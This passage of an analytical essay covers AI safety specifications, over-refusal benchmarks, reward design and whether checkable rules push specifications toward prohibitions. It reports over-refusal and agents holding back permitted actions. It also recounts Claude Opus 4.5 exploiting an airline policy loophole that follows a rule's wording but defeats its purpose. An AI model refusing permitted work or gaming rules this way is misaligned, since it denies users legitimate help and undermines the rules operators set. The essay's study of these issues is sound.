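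The benefit extended to biology, where mistakes could be especially dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the matched models were equally safe, and the one with the new training was about half a point more helpful. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe response to these prompts, graders rated the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. In a separate test on requests about illegal behavior, outside reviewers rated a third fewer responses clearly unsafe from the matched model with the new training than from the other.

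*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that tries to improve safe responses with explanations and alternatives. Its own method keeps the model's decision to refuse and changes only what the refusal offers the user.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Leading models now rarely refuse harmless requests in some general safety tests. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results, Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.04% of benign requests related to child safety, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. Progress is less even in cybersecurity, where Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, tested as a coding assistant, refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

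Refusal rates are much higher in some specialized fields. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing proteins. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task with different targets. One set asked for a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein, a tuberculosis protein, or a bacterial toxin. Across all the prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

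A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right prompts, so Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, which in this setting is

J = share of higher-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

J is the share of higher-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. One that refuses 90% of the higher-risk prompts and 10% of the harmless ones scores 0.8. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the higher-risk prompts.

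Even J depends on which prompts a model ought to refuse. Weidener and colleagues assigned risk levels from official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but a protein that binds to a toxin could be the basis of a treatment. Half of the 18 models in one analysis gave hedged, partial help with the higher-risk prompts. Such help might be a good safe completion or a dangerous leak, and counting refusals doesn't show which.

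Some of these refusals may have little to do with the reward used in training. Anthropic's models were the most likely to refuse, and 99.8% of their refusals had the same recorded reason. Weidener and colleagues think these were standard refusals from somewhere in Anthropic's service, rather than the result of the model reasoning about each case. Anthropic's Claude Fable models also rely on classifiers, separate programs that can block a request. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in one set of outside tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system handed about 8% of tasks to an older model. Another tester found that the system refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

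*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests a similar choice by asking models whether to let an agent's next action proceed or put it on hold. The models held back 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and let through only 1.0% of those that should have waited, so their mistakes were mostly on the side of inaction. These rates don't predict how often agents hold back in everyday work, because many of the scenarios are designed to tempt a model into excessive caution.

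### Obeying the wording of a rule

A model can also follow a prohibition exactly and still defeat its purpose. In a simulated airline help desk, the policy forbade changes to flights on the cheapest tickets but allowed customers to upgrade those tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested upgrading a customer's ticket first and then changing the flight. A grader that checked only for flight changes on the cheapest tickets would have found no violation.

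In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's account of this case, in which clearer wording stopped the behavior. Mowshowitz largely defends the model, arguing that a good human agent might do the same and that a company should fix the rule if it objects. But Mowshowitz thinks the model should follow the spirit of the rules when explicitly instructed to.

The airline case involves the opposite pressure from the one that produces evasiveness. A model has reason to stay silent when nothing rewards helping, but it has reason to exploit a loophole when helping earns a large reward and only the wording of a rule stands in the way. Increasing the reward for helpfulness could therefore make a model less evasive but more likely to look for loopholes. An instruction to respect the purpose of every rule would cover loopholes that nobody foresaw, but graders would then have to agree on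 each rule's purpose.

### When one violation is too many

Refusing some harmless requests can be worthwhile if a single violation would be serious enough. Suppose one in 10,000 biology requests comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 requests, it would block about 500 harmless ones and have a 95% chance of blocking the attacker's request. That many refusals could be reasonable to prevent a biological attack, though they would be absurd if the filter were only preventing an insult.

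OpenAI's multiplied reward also requires care because a severe violation earns 0, which is no worse than a useless reply. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a 10% chance of containing a severe violation, but is otherwise perfectly safe. Its average reward is 0.81, so it beats a safe overview that scores 0.7. Subtracting another 5 points for a severe violation would lower the detailed answer's average to 0.31. For the gravest harms, a large separate penalty can therefore discourage risky answers that the multiplied reward would favor. The same penalty would make a model too cautious if developers applied it to minor faults or if the grader often raised false alarms.

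Developers can also enforce a strict prohibition outside training. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had chosen a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cybersecurity, and that its classifiers would still block some benign requests. A strict filter can increase access overall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model, and that Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos.

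But the seriousness of a possible attack doesn't justify every refusal on the same subject. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The company had come to judge most of the original blocks unnecessary.

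## Does the need for checkable rules push specifications toward prohibitions?

The need to check rules pushes authors toward precise wording. Whether they write a prohibition or a positive requirement seems to depend mostly on how many conversations the rule has to cover. Authors write rubrics for one prompt at a time, and most of the criteria state what a response should do. Rules for every conversation lean more toward prohibitions, but there is little evidence that checking is the cause.

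The proposed mechanism is selection. A developer drafts rules, has graders apply them, and keeps the ones on which graders agree. If prohibitions pass this test more often than aims do, each revision removes a larger share of the aims. Suppose a draft has 20 prohibitions and 20 aims, and each revision drops 10% of the prohibitions and 40% of the aims. After three revisions, about 15 prohibitions and four aims remain, even though nobody intended to favor prohibitions. The argument fails if developers keep rules they can't test, or rewrite untestable aims as specific requirements instead of dropping them.

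### When only some work is measured

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out economists' standard model of how measurement distorts effort. In the model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

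In a simple version, the worker divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The worker's gain is

wage + α × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where α is the bonus per unit of measured work and C is the cost of the total effort. If α is zero, the worker doesn't mind how the effort is divided and may as well do what the employer wants. With any positive α, an hour on the unmeasured task costs as much as an hour on the measured one and earns nothing, so all the effort goes to the measured task. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do better to pay a flat wage, even though one task is easy to measure.

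Specification writers resemble this worker if their employer judges them by how reliably graders can apply their rules. They would then spend their time on testable rules and leave "be warm" vague. But nothing published shows that any developer judges them this way, and they often share the employer's concern for the whole result. Writing testable rules and describing aims such as warmth can also help each other, since a team that works out exactly what counts as a lecture may come to understand warmth better.

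The multitask model predicts a shift toward whatever is measured, not toward prohibitions in particular. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics mainly measured inclusion, with 90.2% of the weight on including things, and the trained model padded its answers. The multitask model can therefore support the drift hypothesis only if prohibitions are easier to measure than other rules.

### Rules and standards in law

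Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between "rules" and "standards". Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by how much of the law's content is settled before people act. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour sets the limit in advance, while a ban on driving at an "excessive speed" leaves a court to decide afterward whether a particular speed was excessive. The speed limit takes more work to draft, because someone has to determine the right number, but it is easier for drivers to follow and for courts to apply. Kaplow concludes that rules become more attractive the more often the law applies.

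Let D be the extra cost of drafting a precise rule and s the saving each time a grader applies it. The precise rule is cheaper overall when the number of verdicts n satisfies

n > D / s.

If a precise rule costs $2,000 more to draft and saves two cents per verdict, it pays for itself after 100,000 verdicts. A training run can need more verdicts than that, so Kaplow's argument gives developers a strong reason to prefer precise rules, but no reason to prefer prohibitions, because both speed laws are prohibitions.

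Courts have even struck down prohibitions for being too vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1971 US case in which a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies failed for this reason. A grader enforcing "is not preachy" has much the same problem as a police officer deciding whether an assembly is annoying.

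The comparison with law is imperfect, and the difference makes vague wording riskier for AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the US Constitution is four pages long and that lawyers have written vast amounts about what it means. Courts can make a short text workable because earlier decisions bind later ones, so a standard gradually acquires the detail of a rule. But a grader's verdict that one reply is preachy has no effect on its next verdict. He and colleagues argue that the value of broad standards depends on institutions that guard against misinterpretation, and that methods such as Constitutional AI lack these institutions.

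### Counting prohibitions

Sparrow's rules look like good evidence for the drift hypothesis. DeepMind's researchers wrote them for raters and a classifier to check one at a time. Judged by their full wording, 20 of the 23 rules are prohibitions. The names of 18 of these begin with "no" or "not". The other two are "general harm", which forbids harmful statements, and "be plausible", which counts only because it amounts to a ban on implausible statements.

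The need for checkable rules did affect which rules Glaese and colleagues chose. They concentrated on harms that a rule in ordinary language could describe and that training on human feedback could reduce, and set aside goals such as social and environmental justice. Because earlier researchers had found "toxicity" ambiguous, the team replaced that vague prohibition with several more precise ones, based on narrower definitions such as those in a published classification of abusive language.

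Most of the prohibitions probably arose simply because the rules were based on a classification of harms, and such rules naturally forbid the harms listed. Sparrow also had a separate preference score to reward helpfulness, so it had less need for rules about it. The count therefore doesn't show that positive rules were dropped because they failed a test.

A longer list gives a different result. Cheng describes the constitution behind Anthropic's Constitutional AI as "primarily negative" and credits its success to that. A study by He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Your response must". The table sorts them by their main instruction. The last column covers the 19 rules that the study lists as causing the most disagreement when five language models judged the same 1,000 real conversations.

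| Main instruction | Rules | Among the 19 most disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid or do not do something | 20 | 3 |
| Minimize something | 9 | 2 |
| Do or show something good | 20 | 11 |
| A mixture of these | 7 | 3 |

Only 20 of the 56 rules are plain prohibitions, and another 20 ask for something good, so "primarily negative" is an exaggeration. But the last column supports the idea that prohibitions are easier to apply. More than half of the rules that ask for something good are among the most disputed, compared with 3 of the 20 prohibitions.

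Much of that difference could come from the conversations tested. Very few ordinary replies are threatening, so five graders will nearly always agree that a reply meets the rule that it "must not be threatening or aggressive". The most disputed rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and protection against discrimination, and at least one grader dissented in 94% of the conversations. That rule is hard to apply to a recipe or a piece of code. One grader might pass a recipe because nothing in it violates equality, while another fails it because it doesn't mention equality at all. A prohibition doesn't raise this problem because a response on an unrelated subject passes.

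### Rewriting rules so that graders agree

He and colleagues came closest to testing the drift hypothesis when they trained a small language model to rewrite rules so that different readers would reach the same verdict. A larger model played the readers. It judged each response under 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as keeping to the literal text or following the rule's purpose. If a share p of the 12 readings passes a response, the disagreement is

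H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of 11 to 1 gives 0.41. The rewriting model earned 80% of its reward for reducing disagreement and 20% for staying close to the original wording.

The researchers chose the five rules with the most disagreement under these 12 readings. None of the five rules was worded as a prohibition. The table shows the best rewrites, slightly shortened, and the average disagreement on 5,000 conversations kept out of training.

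| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Do not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
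| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Three of the five rules became prohibitions, as the drift hypothesis predicts. But readers also ended up disagreeing very little about the two that remained requests, and one of those had the least disagreement of all five. Turning a rule into a prohibition was evidently not the only way to make readers agree.

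The three prohibitions also demand less than the rules they replaced. A recipe arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it certainly follows the new one because it doesn't condone torture. The new wording removes this ambiguity by allowing responses that don't mention torture. He and colleagues point out this difference in meaning, although most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change. If authors revised a whole specification this way, they could lose many of its positive duties while thinking they had only clarified them.

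The researchers also produced rewrites in other ways, bringing the total to 35. Of these, 22 are worded as requests, ten as prohibitions and three as both. Half of the ten prohibitions came from one version of the rewriting model, which was trained only on the rule about freedom of thought and turned all five rules into prohibitions. Versions trained only on the torture rule, the privacy rule or the rule about long-term risks turned all five into requests. The same reward could therefore lead a model to favor either form.

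Rewriting rules to increase agreement can also produce an absurd positive requirement. One method, which used instructions and examples instead of training, turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a rule that a response "must include at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can check for a song more easily than they can estimate risks to humanity, but the new rule no longer serves the original purpose.

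The experiment can't show that checking pushes human authors toward prohibitions. A model with seven billion parameters wrote the rules, and the researchers didn't train a comparison version for another goal, such as making rules easier to read, so we can't tell how many prohibitions the model would have written anyway.

### Which wording works better?

Another possible reason for authors to choose prohibitions is that models learn them better. The main study of this, *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), compared positively and negatively worded principles in two ways and got opposite results.

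Kyrychenko and colleagues first asked which principles lead a grader to choose as people do. They had Llama-3-8B, a small language model, apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations, each with two possible responses. Its choices agreed with people's 57.8% of the time on average. The odds of agreement were 1.27 times as high under positive principles as under negative ones. The researchers describe positive principles as 27% more likely to match human preferences, but this overstates the change in probability because 1.27 is a ratio of odds. If negative principles led to agreement 55% of the time, positive ones would do so about 61% of the time.

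The principles in the two groups also differed in content. Principles against giving financial advice and against building a relationship with the user were among those with the lowest agreement, at about 51%, barely better than guessing. Few pairs of responses differ in whether they give financial advice, so such a principle seldom helps a grader choose between them, whereas "Choose the response that is more helpful" applies to nearly every pair. A narrow prohibition can therefore be easy to check but useless for choosing between two ordinary answers.

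The researchers then trained a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles, using 11,230 conversations about avoiding harm. For each principle, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B chose between the model's responses from before and after this training. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. It won 62.7% of comparisons on being less threatening but only 25.7% on being friendly.

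The training data could explain this apparent advantage for prohibitions. A model trained on conversations about harm will probably become more cautious, which helps with rules about threats and medical advice but hurts friendliness. Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that the high-scoring negative principles also tend to be more specific than the low-scoring positive ones. The lowest score went to a principle they class as negative, another version of the rule against preachiness, which asks for moral awareness "without sounding excessively condescending, reactive, obnoxious, or condemnatory."

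The measurements are also sensitive to wording. The trained model won 57.7% of comparisons when the principle was to choose the response that is "most harmless, helpful, and honest", but 33.7% when it was to choose the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". Both principles are positive and name the same three qualities. If the order of three adjectives can shift the win rate by 24 points, the gap between positive and negative principles is hard to interpret.

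An author who relied on these results would write positive principles to match human choices and negative ones to raise measured compliance after training. The drift hypothesis therefore depends on developers caring more about compliance figures than about whether people like the responses.

### Published violation rates

Compliance figures can be prominent. The Sparrow paper, for example, gives its 8% violation rate in the abstract. Calculating such a figure requires counting definite events, and "the chatbot made a threat" is easier to count than "the chatbot was not warm enough".

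A developer that wants a low violation rate has good reason to train its model harder against violations, but it won't necessarily add prohibitions to its specification, because each one is another rule that the model can publicly break. A developer that cared only about this rate would do better to write few rules, or rules so vague that nobody could prove a violation.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its description of its own principles matches its behavior. The models often gave the same general principle for many kinds of request. Their explanations sounded reasonable but were "too underspecified to constrain behavior", so the researchers had to make the models state distinct rules for distinct requests. They also used several judges with different assumptions, because a single judge might accept a very loose reading of a rule such as "be safe". The reward for consistency had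 encouraged vagueness, the opposite of what the drift hypothesis predicts.

Developers and outside testers also publish how often models fail to help, for example by refusing harmless requests. These measures also count definite events, and a model does better on them if its specification tells it to answer.

### Three companies' specifications

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is evidence against the idea that the need for testing steadily pushes specifications toward prohibitions. The company has trained models on written principles since 2022, so such a push should have shown up by then. Instead, according to *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic accepts that firm rules make a model's behavior more predictable, more transparent and easier to test, but it prefers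 judgment in most cases because models can apply rules badly in unforeseen situations.

Anthropic also worries about what else a model learns from a rigid rule. The constitution gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional subjects. If Claude had to follow it even when it didn't serve the user, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. The rule is positive, specific and easy to check, so the objection is to rigidity, regardless of whether rules are prohibitions or requirements.

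The few firm rules that Anthropic kept are all prohibitions, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. According to the constitution, Claude can always obey all of them at once because it can always refuse. A firm duty to *prevent* such attacks would lack this guarantee and could justify drastic action. This choice only partly fits the drift hypothesis. The rules are meant to be reliable, and testability is one reason for them, but Anthropic chose them mainly because the possible harm is so severe.

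OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a similar division. The 2025 text describes its highest level of rules, which neither developers nor users can override, as mostly prohibitive. These rules cover matters such as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm. The lowest level, made up of defaults that a user can change, mixes aims such as "Be warm" with prohibitions such as a ban on unprompted personal comments. Unlike Anthropic's constitution, the *Model Spec* also illustrates many of its vaguer aims with sample replies marked as good or bad, which makes the aims easier to check without turning them into prohibitions.

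A published method for testing compliance doesn't require prohibitions either. SpecEval, an automated audit from 2025, extracts statements from developers' specifications, generates prompts to test each one, and has language models judge the replies. According to *Self-CTRL*, the principles SpecEval found in Claude's constitution range from general ones, such as minimizing harm, to ones about a single matter, such as encouragement of self-harm. The audit included the broad goals, though the judges may be less reliable on them.

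Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is the most restrictive of the three in tone. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so its emphasis can't have come from dropping aims that graders failed to check during training. Microsoft may have had future testing in mind, but a concern with human control is enough to explain the rules. The shutdown rule, one of the central ones, is also worded as something the model must do.

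### One prompt or every conversation

Guides to writing rubrics are meant to make criteria easy to grade, so they recommend specific criteria with yes-or-no answers. The criteria that people then write mostly ask for things rather than forbid them. Shen and colleagues, who use only positive weights, derive an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the wrong response. In their analysis, a set of criteria is better when the criteria separate good responses from bad ones and don't duplicate one another, regardless of whether they ask for something or forbid it.

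Their procedure would remove many prohibitions, because it splits criteria that several sample responses meet. Eight competent replies to the student who failed an exam would all meet "does not insult the student", so that rule would not stay in its original form. A safety specification needs the same rule because violations should be rare. Selecting criteria for useful grading therefore tends to remove common prohibitions from a rubric, though it may affect a specification differently.

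Other tools that produce principles also shape their wording, but not always toward prohibitions. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes instructions for a model that infers principles from people's choices. Each principle must begin "Select the response that" and have no more than 20 words. When a principle gives wrong answers, the model must add conditions, exceptions or more precise language, but it doesn't have to turn the principle into a prohibition.

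Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, studied ten teams that OpenAI funded to consult the public about AI behavior. Most of the teams collected abstract principles, probably because their voting software and Constitutional AI both required them. One team instead asked people to choose between responses to specific cases, such as a guest who refuses to leave an apartment. The intended use clearly influenced what people wrote, but for most teams it led to more abstract rules, which are harder to check.

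Checking favors precise rules, and the number of conversations a rule must cover limits which precise rules an author can write. This is a better explanation than a general drift toward prohibitions. Precise requests are easy to find for a single prompt. The student's rubric can include "mentions the resit deadline" because its author has read the student's message. That requirement would make no sense in a specification, since most users have no resit, while "Does not insult the user" makes sense in both. An author who wants short, precise rules that apply to every conversation will therefore find many more prohibitions than requests.

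This would explain why medical rubrics mostly list things to include while Sparrow's rules mostly list things to avoid, though both were meant to produce reliable verdicts. It also fits He and colleagues' rewrites, in which the rule about torture became a prohibition when it was revised to produce a clear verdict on recipes and computer code.

Rule writers can get around the limit by adding a condition. For example, OpenAI's policy for rule-based rewards requires a response to encourage the user to seek professional help when the user asks about self-harm. A rule of the form "if the user raises X, include Y" is positive, precise and applicable to every conversation, because a response passes automatically when X doesn't come up. The drawback is that the writer has to think of each X in advance, whereas one prohibition on insults covers every subject. A team with little time would probably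 write the prohibition and leave the conditional rules for later.

No published study appears to have varied how checkable rules had to be and then observed what human authors wrote. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give several groups of authors the same aims for a chatbot, then tell half the groups that a language model would grade every rule and the other half that people would read the rules for guidance. Within each half, some authors would write for a single conversation and others for all conversations. People who didn't know which instructions each author had received would then label each rule as precise or vague, and as a prohibition or a request.

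If the need for checkable rules itself leads people to write prohibitions, we should expect those who anticipate automatic grading to write more of them even for a single conversation. If it only makes people more precise, we should expect more specific requests for a single conversation, and more prohibitions only when the rules have to cover every situation.
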